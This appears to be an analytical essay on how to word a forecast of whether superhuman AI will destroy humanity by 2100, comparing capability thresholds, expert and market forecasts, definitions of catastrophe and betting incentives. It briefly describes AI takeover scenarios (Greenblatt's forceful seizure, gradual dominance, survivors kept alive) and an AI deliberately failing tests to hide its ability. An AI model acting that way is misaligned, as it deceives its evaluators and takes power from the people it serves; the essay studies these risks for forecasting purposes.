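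Hadshar found plainer inconsistencies in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance that world output would exceed its previous record by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The AI specialists' median was 5 percent. The same survey asked about "transformative AI" by 2070, which the organizers defined as the same growth, and the specialists' median was 15 percent. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so nobody can consistently give the earlier date the higher probability. Only 23 specialists answered, but the 78 superforecasters who answered made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

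The superforecasters' answers also depended on whether they were asked for a probability or for agreement with a statement. About 26 percent of them gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50 percent, while about 38 percent agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years, which meant by the end of 2072. The two extra years are unlikely to explain much of that difference.

A threshold can also allow an AI to fail to surpass humans in a few domains. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used "AI that exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in >95% of economically relevant domains". They asked about it in two groups of eleven people, one doubtful that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and the other worried that it would. The median probability that such AI would exist by 2100 was 90 percent among the doubters and 88 percent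 among the worried group, but their median probabilities of the catastrophe were 0.12 percent and 20 percent. If the catastrophe requires such an AI, dividing each group's second figure by its first gives a rough probability of catastrophe given that the AI exists. This is about 0.13 percent for the doubters and 23 percent for the worried group, so nearly all of their disagreement is about what would happen once such AI existed.

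The two groups disagree again when the threshold is higher. One of the main disagreements Rosenberg and colleagues list is how long it will take until AI is far beyond humans in all relevant domains. Some doubters expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Both groups also forecast when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, which is a threshold of social transformation. The worried group's median was 2045, and the doubters' was 2450.

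### Lists of tests

A public forecasting site can't use "every task", because its administrators have to resolve the question. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, gave four criteria that a single system must meet:

- It passes a fairly easy Turing test, in which judges converse by text and try to tell the program from a person.
- It answers at least 90 percent of a set of puzzles about what the pronouns in a sentence refer to.
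- It reaches the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test.
- It learns the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

A companion question omits the word "weakly" and sets harder criteria. According to a copy on another site, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges instructed to ask difficult questions. It must also direct a robot to assemble a detailed model car from the printed instructions, solve 90 percent of a set of programming problems on the first attempt, and average 90 percent on a broad knowledge test, with at least 75 percent in every subject.

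In mid-2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027 for the weak version of the question and November 2030 for the harder one. The middle half of the forecast for the harder version was wide, running from March 2028 to October 2036. In October 2025 the medians had been October 2027 and June 2033, so the median for the harder version had moved about two and a half years earlier, while the other had moved by only a month.

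These dates are much earlier than the surveys' 2047, partly because the targets are easier. Assembling a model car, for example, is much easier for a robot than running a car factory. A website can resolve a question only if it replaces a broad idea with something narrow enough to verify, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that this biases such forecasts toward early dates.

The tournament's question about "advanced AI" used a similar list of criteria, harder than those of the weak Metaculus question and easier than those of the other. In October 2022 the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, while Metaculus users gave 2028 for the easier list and 2040 for the harder one. The difference in wording explains little of the gap between superforecasters and Metaculus users, because the superforecasters' date was twenty years later than the one Metaculus users gave for the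 harder list.

### Milestones inside an AI company

The AI Futures Project, a small group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, defines its first milestones by what a company would be willing to give up. An Automated Coder, which replaced the "superhuman coder" in the group's earlier work, exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). To meet this definition, the AI must be able to carry on without the engineers, so a tool can be indispensable and still not qualify. No company could do without compilers, the programs that turn code into something a machine can run, but a company that fired its engineers and kept its compilers would produce nothing.

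The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. After that comes top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes as at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's model sets a higher threshold for ASI, whose lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

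The group's forecasts have changed quickly. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November all the forecasters who wrote the update thought that the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone, would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

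The main reason was a report by the evaluation organization METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it historically had and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent. This surprise is a good reason to revise the forecast, but it is also evidence that the model was wrong, and they admit that they don't yet know why. METR was also quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace.

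In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Thezvi also expects TED-AI or full superintelligence to follow quickly, because automated researchers would work on building better AI. If that's right, the choice of milestone hardly matters for a forecast to 2100, since a world that reaches one will soon reach the rest. Metaculus users are less sure, with a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and superintelligence and a middle range from about eight months to nearly ten years.

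### Economic growth

"Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The tournament's organizers set the threshold at growth of more than 15 percent in world output in a single year, which is useful because economists already collect the figures.

The superforecasters gave such growth a 2.75 percent chance by 2100. If the draft question had used this threshold, their answer to it could not consistently have exceeded 2.75 percent, however dangerous they thought AI was, because the AI would have had to produce that growth before destroying humanity. They might well have given a higher figure for an AI destroying humanity without ever raising incomes.

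The main thresholds compare as follows.

| Threshold | Stage | Forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Capability | Median September 2027 | Metaculus users, mid-2026 |
| General AI (harder list) | Capability | Median November 2030 | Metaculus users, mid-2026 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Capability | Probably in 2027 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
| TED-AI | Capability | 35–65% before 2028 | AI Futures Project, November 2026 |
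| HLMI | Capability | Median 2047 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| Better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains | Capability | 90% and 88% by 2100 | Doubters and worried experts, 2023 |
| Full automation of labor | Deployment, according to Sarma and colleagues | Median 2116 | AI researchers, 2023 |
| AI displaces humans as the main force in the world | Social transformation | Medians 2450 and 2045 | Doubters and worried experts, 2023 |
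| World output grows by over 15% in a year | Social transformation | 2.75% by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 |

The rows differ in who answered, when they answered and what they were asked, so we can't attribute the whole spread to definitions. The best evidence for the effect of definitions comes from cases where the same people answered several questions, and their answers still differed by decades.

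### Ways of checking

The easiest check to run is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) builds one from tests that psychologists use on people. The benchmark covers ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and a score of 100 percent means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent, with serious weaknesses in long-term memory.

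A test of this kind can show that an AI has reached the human level but is much less useful above it. Once a system answers everything correctly, nobody can tell from the score whether it is slightly better than people or far better. Benchmarks also become less informative over time. Sarma and colleagues note that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years, and that test questions leak into the data companies use to train their models.

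IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* illustrates the danger of false positives with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues. A system can also fail a test unfairly, for example because the format is unfamiliar.

A single score can also hide how consistent a system is. Suppose two AI systems each get 97 percent on a test of 100 questions, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other always fails the same three questions. If an examiner asks each system every question ten times, the second will answer 97 questions correctly every time. The first will do so for only about 74, because 0.97 to the tenth power is about 0.74. A long plan is more like the repeated test than the single one, since an error at any step can ruin it.

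Time-based benchmarks are meant to be closer to real work. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. For Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, this was nearly five hours. The AI Futures Project first used these measurements to predict the Automated Coder, but Lifland and colleagues later saw two large weaknesses in the method. Nobody knows what finite task length, if any, corresponds to replacing a company's engineers, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend will steepen.

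They now prefer to ask how much faster AI makes the engineers at AI companies. An engineer who works at 1.5 times the old speed has gained 0.5, and they assume this gain doubles at regular intervals. After two doublings the gain is 2, so the engineer works at three times the old speed. The method measures how much AI helps with real projects, but much of the data is self-reported by engineers, and a large speedup doesn't mean that AI can work without them.

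Another check is for a client to give the same paid commission to an AI and to professionals, and judge the results without knowing who produced which. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* adds price to this comparison by dividing the number of tasks a system completes per hour, at or above a set quality, by its hourly cost. An AI that finishes 30 acceptable tasks an hour for $60 completes 0.5 per dollar. If a team of experts finishes two an hour for $200, it completes 0.01 per dollar, and the AI is 50 times better value. But the measure counts all work above the required quality equally, so the AI could score higher without ever matching the team's best work.

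The remaining option is to ask experts. One question in the tournament was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 percent by 2030, 20.5 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2100. An expert judge can consider any kind of evidence, including work that no test anticipated, and doesn't have to wait for an AI to pass a specific test, such as having a robot assemble a model car.

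But forecasters also have to predict how an arbiter will rule. These superforecasters thought it more likely that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050 than that AGI, as the later survey defined it, would exist by 2070. Either they expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard or they had not thought the two answers through.

### Passing on average and failing on coverage

Whatever the method, somebody has to combine many results into one verdict. The *Operational Kardashev-Style Scale*, with its margins in standard errors, does this by coverage. The AI covers a family of tasks if its margin there is at least 2, and coverage is the share of families it covers:

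$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{families in which the margin is at least 2}}{\text{all families}}$$

For superintelligence, Γ must be at least 0.95. Suppose there are 20 families, and compare an uneven AI with an even one.

| | Uneven AI | Even AI |
|---|---|---|
| Margin in 17 families | 6 | 2.5 |
| Margin in the other 3 families | −4 | 2.5 |
| Average margin | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Coverage | 85% | 100% |

The uneven AI's average margin is (17 × 6 − 3 × 4)/20, or 4.5, which is more than twice the margin the rule requires in a family. It still fails because it reaches the required margin in only 17 of the 20 families. The even AI passes with a much lower average. These are the right results for a forecast about destruction, at least if the three families where the uneven AI falls short include something like long-range planning.

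But the result depends on how the organizers divide the tasks into families. If they merge the uneven AI's three weak families into one and split each of the strong ones in two, there are 35 families and the AI covers 34 of them, or 97 percent. Halving the number of tasks in a family lowers the margin from 6 to about 4.2, which is still enough. The same AI now passes instead of failing, so the list of families has to be public before testing starts.

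The rule on the scale also requires the AI to reach the margin in every family. This makes the 95 percent redundant, and the paper keeps that figure only as a reminder. A drawback of the stricter rule is that chance variation can fail an AI whose true margin is high enough. If an AI's true margin is 3 in all 20 families, its measured margin in any one family will fall below the required 2 about 16 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, it will pass in all 20 only about 3 percent of the time, and in at least 19 about 15 percent of the time. Testing it on four times as many tasks would double its true margin to 6, and it would then almost always pass.

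So if an AI must get a perfect score, whether it passes depends mostly on the size of the examination, unless the examination is very large. Allowing one failure in twenty helps a little.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

According to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak Metaculus question's four criteria as met in February 2026, all but the video game. Metaculus still listed the question as open in mid-2026. The forecast date had hardly moved since the previous autumn, perhaps because the remaining criterion depended less on how fast AI was improving than on whether anyone would train a general system on an Atari game and document the result.

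AI progressed faster in mathematics than many experts expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts gave this a probability of 81 percent or more and another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. About a year later, in September 2026, AI systems settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November with AI's help. AI had still not clearly crossed any of the thresholds for general ability in the table.

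Forecasting is a useful test of how finely to divide the tasks. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found them significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Experts there expected them to be better by now but still behind top superforecasters. AI might therefore cover forecasting if it counts as one family of tasks, but would probably not cover conditional forecasting if that counts as a separate family. The distinction matters because a large part of making plans is asking what would happen if circumstances changed.

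The AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher milestone was still a forecast in November 2026, even at companies where AI had sped up research considerably. TED-AI and HLMI require more than that. The thresholds based on social transformation are further off. People still do most of the paid work they did before, and world output is growing far more slowly than 15 percent a year. AI is superhuman at some of the hardest things people do, but it hasn't met the draft question's definition, which requires it to beat whole fields of experts at virtually everything.

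### Rewriting the threshold

The draft question should use the capability stage, so that a secret system counts. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" can mean at least 95 percent of the task families on a list made in advance, and "reliably" can mean a better result in at least nine out of ten comparisons. Unlike a margin in standard errors, the share of comparisons won doesn't grow just because the examiners add more tasks. An AI that alternates between very good and very bad attempts won't meet this standard.

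Since the teams of experts are hypothetical, these comparisons will mostly be estimates, so a panel will have to make them. The panel should be able to consider benchmarks, paid work and anything else the AI has done, and to reach its verdict after the event, because an AI that meant harm might fail its tests on purpose. It shouldn't be allowed to conclude that the AI was superhuman just because it destroyed humanity. An ordinary system connected to the wrong weapons could do that, and under such a rule it would count as superhuman too.

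The standard is higher than that of Rosenberg and colleagues, who compared AI with humans in general and not with coordinated teams of experts. A forecaster who gave their version 90 percent by 2100 should therefore give this one less. The question now reads:

"Will superhuman AI destroy humanity by 2100? Superhuman AI means AI, released or not, that can outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts in at least 95 percent of the families of cognitive tasks on a list published in advance. To outperform the experts in a family, the AI must produce the better result in at least nine out of ten comparisons. It may take at most one year, while the experts get ten years and the technology of 2010. A panel of independent experts decides whether an AI met this standard and may not count the destruction of humanity as evidence that it did."

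## Defining human destruction so that the forecast can be settled

A panel that has found an AI to be superhuman still has to decide whether the AI destroyed humanity. Forecasters have used four main definitions of that outcome, and each excludes something that many people would call destruction.

| Outcome | Threshold | Example of what it excludes | When a panel could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
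| Global catastrophe | At least a tenth of humanity dies within five years | An AI that takes over without killing many people | Soon afterward |
| Near-extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people are alive | A plague with 800,000 survivors | Probably never, because the panel would be dead |
| Unrecoverable collapse | For a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below 1 million | An AI takeover in which the economy grows | After a million years |
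| Permanent loss of control | People have lost power to AI systems and can never get it back | Mass death that leaves the survivors in charge | Never with certainty |

About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a global catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity means roughly 820 million deaths. Around 60 million people die every year anyway, or almost 4 percent of humanity over five years, so a carefully worded question would cover only the extra deaths.

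Near-extinction is a far higher bar, since 5,000 survivors would be one person in 1.6 million. According to Scientific American, a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. That is over 160 times the 5,000 threshold, so the answer would still be no. Some forecasters have noted that the world's uncontacted peoples alone number about 10,000. To get below 5,000, an AI would have to seek out people who had never heard of it and couldn't threaten it.

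The definition of unrecoverable collapse comes from Rosenberg and colleagues, who counted either such a collapse or extinction as an "existential catastrophe". Their threshold is around 1 percent of world output in 2022, which was about $100 trillion. The collapse has to begin before 2100 and last a million years. This makes "unrecoverable" exact, but it also means that nobody can settle the forecast as a yes on the grounds of collapse until about the year 1,002,100.

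### Why "existential catastrophe" resists definition

Greaves tried a series of definitions of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or anything about as bad, and found problems with nearly all of them. This makes it harder to ask about existential catastrophe in general instead of using numbers, though doing so would be convenient.

Defining the catastrophe as extinction is too narrow, and it has other problems. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count as the catastrophe. Greaves argues that even this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if another intelligent and sentient species took our place. That species could be artificial, so by this standard an AI could kill everyone and build a happy civilization of conscious machines without causing an existential catastrophe. Most people asking whether AI will destroy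 humanity would want the forecast to resolve as "yes" in that case.

A broader definition counts any event in which humanity loses a large fraction of the value of its future. It is hard to apply because nobody can tell at the time whether an event qualifies. If a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of AI and looks permanent, it might still fall in fifty years, and most of the future's value would then not have been lost.

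Greaves's preferred fix is to use expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Suppose a dictatorship takes over and has a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, and the future is worth 100 if people are free, 5 under the dictatorship and 0 if everyone is dead. The takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100, or 5.95, a loss of 94 percent, which is surely large enough to count. Some writers instead speak of humanity's "potential". Greaves rejects reading this as the best future still possible, because that would remain at 100 after the takeover and nothing would have been lost.

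A panel could not use expected value to settle a forecast, though it may well be the right concept for a philosopher. The panel's members would have to agree that life under the dictatorship is worth 5 rather than 40, and that the chance of escape is 1 percent rather than 30. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made the dictatorship impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organizes a resistance and keeps hoping for generations. The catastrophe happened on the day of the takeover, but a panel outside the inner circle would have no grounds for saying so.

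Greaves allows replacing the evaluative words with a plain description of the cases one thinks matter most, but warns that this usually narrows the definition. Forecasting questions need such a description anyway. "Fewer than 5,000 people" is a narrow criterion, but two people with opposite views about the value of the future can agree on whether it has been met.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-known forecasts for the two numerical thresholds come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022 its superforecasters and experts worked through four stages, in which they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, argued in teams and revised. The organizers paid prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as for accuracy. Among much else, participants gave the probability that AI would cause a global catastrophe, and the probability that it would cause extinction or cut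 the population below 5,000. (A separate clause defined what it meant for AI to be the cause.)

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% (AI specialists) |
| Extinction or near-extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |
| Global catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

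Raising the threshold from a tenth of humanity to nearly everyone divides the AI forecast by about six for the superforecasters and by four for the specialists. The medians suggest that if AI did kill a tenth of humanity, superforecasters would see about an 18 percent chance of its killing nearly everyone, and specialists about 25 percent. These figures are rough because they are ratios of medians, but they are close, so most of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause a disaster on that scale, and much less is about how many more people it would kill.

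Forecasts also depend on the deadline. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters were asked to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. They put the chance of extinction from AI at 1 percent by 2100 and 3 percent by 2200, while the AI specialists' estimate rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Superforecasters' low estimates for 2100 therefore partly reflect how long they think the process would take.

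The experts behind these numbers were not a random sample. About 42 percent of them had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since no result would embarrass them for decades.

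Very small probabilities are also hard to elicit. When researchers asked members of the public how likely extinction was, the median answer was 5 percent if the examples they were shown were percentages and 1 in 15 million if the examples were odds. Experts and superforecasters handle probabilities better than the public, but nobody knows how much better, and the difference between 0.38 percent and 0.038 percent could be partly due to the format of the question.

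A track record might decide between the groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On four benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6 percent. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants' accuracy had no significant correlation with how likely they thought extinction was. The experts' better forecasts on the AI benchmarks therefore don't show that they are also right about extinction. A forecaster who expected AI to win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad later than it did could still be right that killing 8 billion people is difficult.

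### Twenty-two people and a thousand years

In spring 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues brought together the eleven doubters and eleven worried experts whose forecasts of powerful AI turned out to be nearly identical. Nine of the doubters were superforecasters. The study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and people in effective altruism recommended the worried experts. For eight weeks both groups read, argued online and talked on video calls. The median doubter spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

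The doubters' median forecast for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The arguments did not cause all of this small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited the attention that politicians and the public began giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Then the researchers changed both the outcome and the deadline. They asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of harms:

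- AI causes extinction, whether on purpose, by accident or through misuse.
- AI with the wrong goals causes the population to fall by half.
- AI causes people's average rating of their own well-being to fall below 4 out of 10.

The worried group's median probability for at least one of these was 40 percent and the doubters' was 30 percent, so a gap of more than a hundredfold had almost disappeared.

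Time explains only part of the difference. The worried group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the doubters spread it over the millennium. If the doubters' 30 percent were spread evenly, a little over 2 percent would fall before 2100, which is almost twenty times their 0.12 percent for an existential catastrophe. The rest of the difference would have to come from the wider list of outcomes, which includes a miserable but populous world. So the doubters doubted a particular kind of disaster by a particular date, and several of them called even their own low numbers worryingly high.

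### A takeover with survivors

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covers only about a quarter of the risk he sees from an AI takeover. He expects AI systems to run the economy after a takeover and expand it enormously, and he expects whoever is in power to keep some people alive. World output would then never fall below $1 trillion, and the population might never fall below 1 million.

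Greenblatt described several ways this could happen. AI systems might seize power by force, kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and leave the rest with a billionth of the available resources, which could still be plenty to live on. They might form a partnership with a powerful country and slowly become the dominant partner, without killing people ever becoming useful. They might win legal rights and outcompete everyone. Or they might kill nearly everybody but freeze a few hundred thousand people and revive humanity later. He conceded that not everyone may see the two peaceful cases as bad, since people alive at the time could live out comfortable lives.

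The organizers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's "destruction of humanity's longterm potential", but couldn't find satisfactory criteria for it after several interviews with experts. Their worried advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough. As a check, the organizers had also asked for the probability that more than 60 percent of people would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32 percent for the worried group and 1 percent for the doubters.

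That check answers part of the objection, because the worried participants evidently didn't share Greenblatt's picture. If they had, their 20 percent would have been a much smaller share of their total concern. But the 60 percent question also leaves out a takeover that kills nobody, so the check can't show how much probability they put on that outcome. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study estimated that extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI, which is close to Greenblatt's ratio.

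Loss of control could have its own question, but the wording is difficult. In Rosenberg and colleagues' question, AI has displaced humans only if its advantage in power over them is at least as large as the one humans held over other species in 2023. The same commenter asked whether this would include people who defer to AI advisers that really do serve their interests, or people who gradually turn themselves into AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noted that not every participant would see the displacement as bad. Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to, and were not successors whom people had knowingly chosen and would still endorse. The organizers liked the first half. It avoids Greaves's problem of permanence because it asks about power at one moment. A panel would still have to judge what AI systems could do if they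 wanted to, and those systems might be supervising the panel.

### Nobody collects on a yes

Even with a perfectly defined threshold, extinction is a poor subject for a bet. Suppose a share costs 5 cents and pays $1 if AI wipes out humanity before 2100. A buyer loses 5 cents if humanity survives and can't use the dollar if it doesn't. Selling therefore makes sense whatever the trader believes, even if they think the chance is 30 percent and would normally buy.

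Selling isn't attractive either. To earn those 5 cents, the seller has to tie up 95 cents until 2100, which would grow to more than $16 at 4 percent interest. So neither side has much reason to correct a wrong price. On Manifold, a site where people trade mostly in play money, markets on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 at one time all stood between 12 and 13 percent. It seems more likely that traders didn't find it worth the trouble to tell the dates apart than that they thought almost all of the danger fell before 2060.

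*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), by contrast, is an ordinary wager about AI. In August 2026 five people bet on whether US output per person would grow by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. One side, which includes the philosopher William MacAskill, put up $60,000 and the other, which includes the economist Benjamin Moll, put up $240,000. The fast-growth side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. If that side wins, its members would be alive to spend the money, though it might be worth less to them in a world that had suddenly become so rich.

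Metaculus users compete for points, so they have no money tied up while they wait for a question to settle. But points awarded in 2100 motivate people even less than money paid then. *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, the site's version of the near-extinction question, written by the user lbiii (2024), had 76 forecasters and stood at 2 percent in October 2025. Metaculus users had also given a 7 percent chance that humanity would be extinct within five years of the first general AI system. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because users expected that system well before 2100.

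### Ways around the problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for years that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, set up a Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. In 2027, before the answer is due, the market cancels all trades and refunds everyone. Until then, gains and losses count toward traders' wealth on the site, so someone who expects the price to rise can buy now and sell at a profit. At one time this market stood at 13 percent while an ordinary market on the same event stood at 5 percent. The higher figure might better reflect what traders believe, because they have less reason to sell automatically. Or the market might attract people who agree with Yudkowsky. The price can't show which explanation is right, because traders are predicting one another and no outcome will settle their bets.

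A bet can also pay the pessimist in advance, so that he can use the money before the world ends. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says the world has not ended if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth. This is a stricter standard than near-extinction, since Caplan would win even if only a few hundred people survived there.

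From the terms of the bet, an observer can infer only whether each man put the chance of the world's ending above or below some threshold. If Caplan could otherwise have invested the $100 at 2 percent above inflation, it would have grown to $129 by 2030, so he profits on average as long as the chance is below about 35 percent. If Yudkowsky values a dollar in 2017 as much as a dollar in 2030, the bet favors him when the chance is above 50 percent.

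A prepaid bet is effectively a loan to the pessimist. Doubling the money in thirteen years works out at 5.5 percent a year above inflation, and neither the optimist nor a bank would be repaid if humanity were destroyed, so a pessimist who can borrow at a lower rate would do better to borrow from a bank. Greg Colbourn, who has taken the pessimist's side of similar bets, faced the same problem with a €10,000 bet. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€*, the only loans available to the pessimist charged about 10 percent, which made the bet look better. But one commenter pointed out that locking up twice the sum as a guarantee defeats the purpose, because the pessimist could have spent that money straight away. Without the guarantee, the optimist has to trust that someone who expected to be dead by the repayment date has kept enough savings to pay.

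For dates after 2030, the tournament scored people on how well they predicted other forecasters' answers, which can be done without waiting for the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this method on questions whose outcomes could be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a group with neither incentive.

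The same paper explains how it can fail. In its example, three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if they all give the same number. A lazy guess is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious work would lead to 500 million. If all three say zero, they win, and none of them gains by working harder alone. The remedy is to include at least one person whom the others know to be diligent. That person will say 500 million, so the others have to do the work too.

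When forecasters are scored on how well they predict another team's answer, diligence may not be enough to produce an accurate forecast of extinction. A forecaster who has good private reasons to put the risk at 30 percent, but knows that the other team will say 1 percent, scores best by answering 1 percent. The tournament therefore asked for people's own forecasts separately, but nothing rewarded those. Participants who were best at predicting others gave lower risks of extinction, which could mean that better forecasters worry less. It could also mean that superforecasters, who are a small community and talk to one another a lot, know what other superforecasters think. Their advantage did come from predicting their own group, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Karger and colleagues admitted in their 2022 proposal that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between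 such scores and real accuracy weakens over longer periods.

A resolution council, a standing panel that settles questions by its own judgment, helps more with vague outcomes than with fatal ones. Two people who trust each other can do without the panel. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* records a $5,000 bet on whether AI will change the world economy dramatically by 2044. Caplan judges whether Karnofsky has won, even though Caplan would have to pay. This works because Caplan cares about his reputation, provided he is alive to defend it. A council on human extinction could never announce a yes, because its members would be dead. A council on loss of control could, but in Greaves's secret dictatorship its members would be among the people who don't know that the dictatorship exists.

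### Rewriting "destroy humanity"

The draft question needs a number of survivors, and 1 million seems better than 5,000. Rosenberg and colleagues used the same figure for collapse, but with a million-year wait that this question would drop. An AI that kept 10,000 people in a reserve would count, and so would a plague that killed 99.99 percent of humanity. Wars and ordinary pandemics would leave far more survivors. No tournament has used this threshold, but the 2022 medians for it would have to lie between those for near-extinction and catastrophe, or 0.38 to 2.13 percent for the superforecasters and 3 to 12 percent for the AI specialists.

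A prediction market on global catastrophe can set an upper limit on the probability for the draft question. To fall from 8.2 billion to 1 million before 2100, the population would have to shrink by an average of 46 percent every five years, so at some point at least a tenth of humanity would have to die within five years. Consistent forecasters therefore can't give the draft question a higher probability than they give that event. If a tenth of humanity died, most people would still be alive to collect on a bet, although the catastrophe might make collecting difficult.

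This definition excludes Greenblatt's scenario of an AI takeover that many people survive. That scenario should have its own question, based on whether AI systems would be able to kill everyone easily. If "destroy" included it, readers couldn't tell whether a forecaster who answered 20 percent expected mass death or a takeover that left people living comfortably.

Two details remain. People might freely choose to live on as digital minds, and a fall in the number of human bodies for that reason isn't destruction. Frozen people, on the other hand, are not alive in any sense that should turn a yes into a no. With the definition of superhuman AI following it unchanged, the question now begins:

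"Will superhuman AI reduce the number of living people below 1 million at any time before January 1, 2100? People count wherever they live, including those who freely chose to continue as digital minds. Frozen people and embryos do not count."

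## Wording the causal link between AI and the catastrophe

The draft question is now whether superhuman AI will reduce the number of living people below 1 million, but it doesn't specify how large a part the AI must play. Suppose a president launches nuclear missiles because an AI system reported an attack that wasn't happening. One panel could hold the system responsible and another the president, even if both panels agreed on all the facts.

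Surveys, forecasting questions and laws describe the causal link between AI and a catastrophe in a few words, such as "due to", "resulting principally from" or "materially contribute". In several of the cases people worry about most, these phrases lead to different answers about whether to attribute the catastrophe to AI, even though they sound similar.

### The but-for test and proximate cause

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which X caused Y if Y would not have happened without X. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist crossing on green, running the light caused the collision because the collision would not have happened otherwise.

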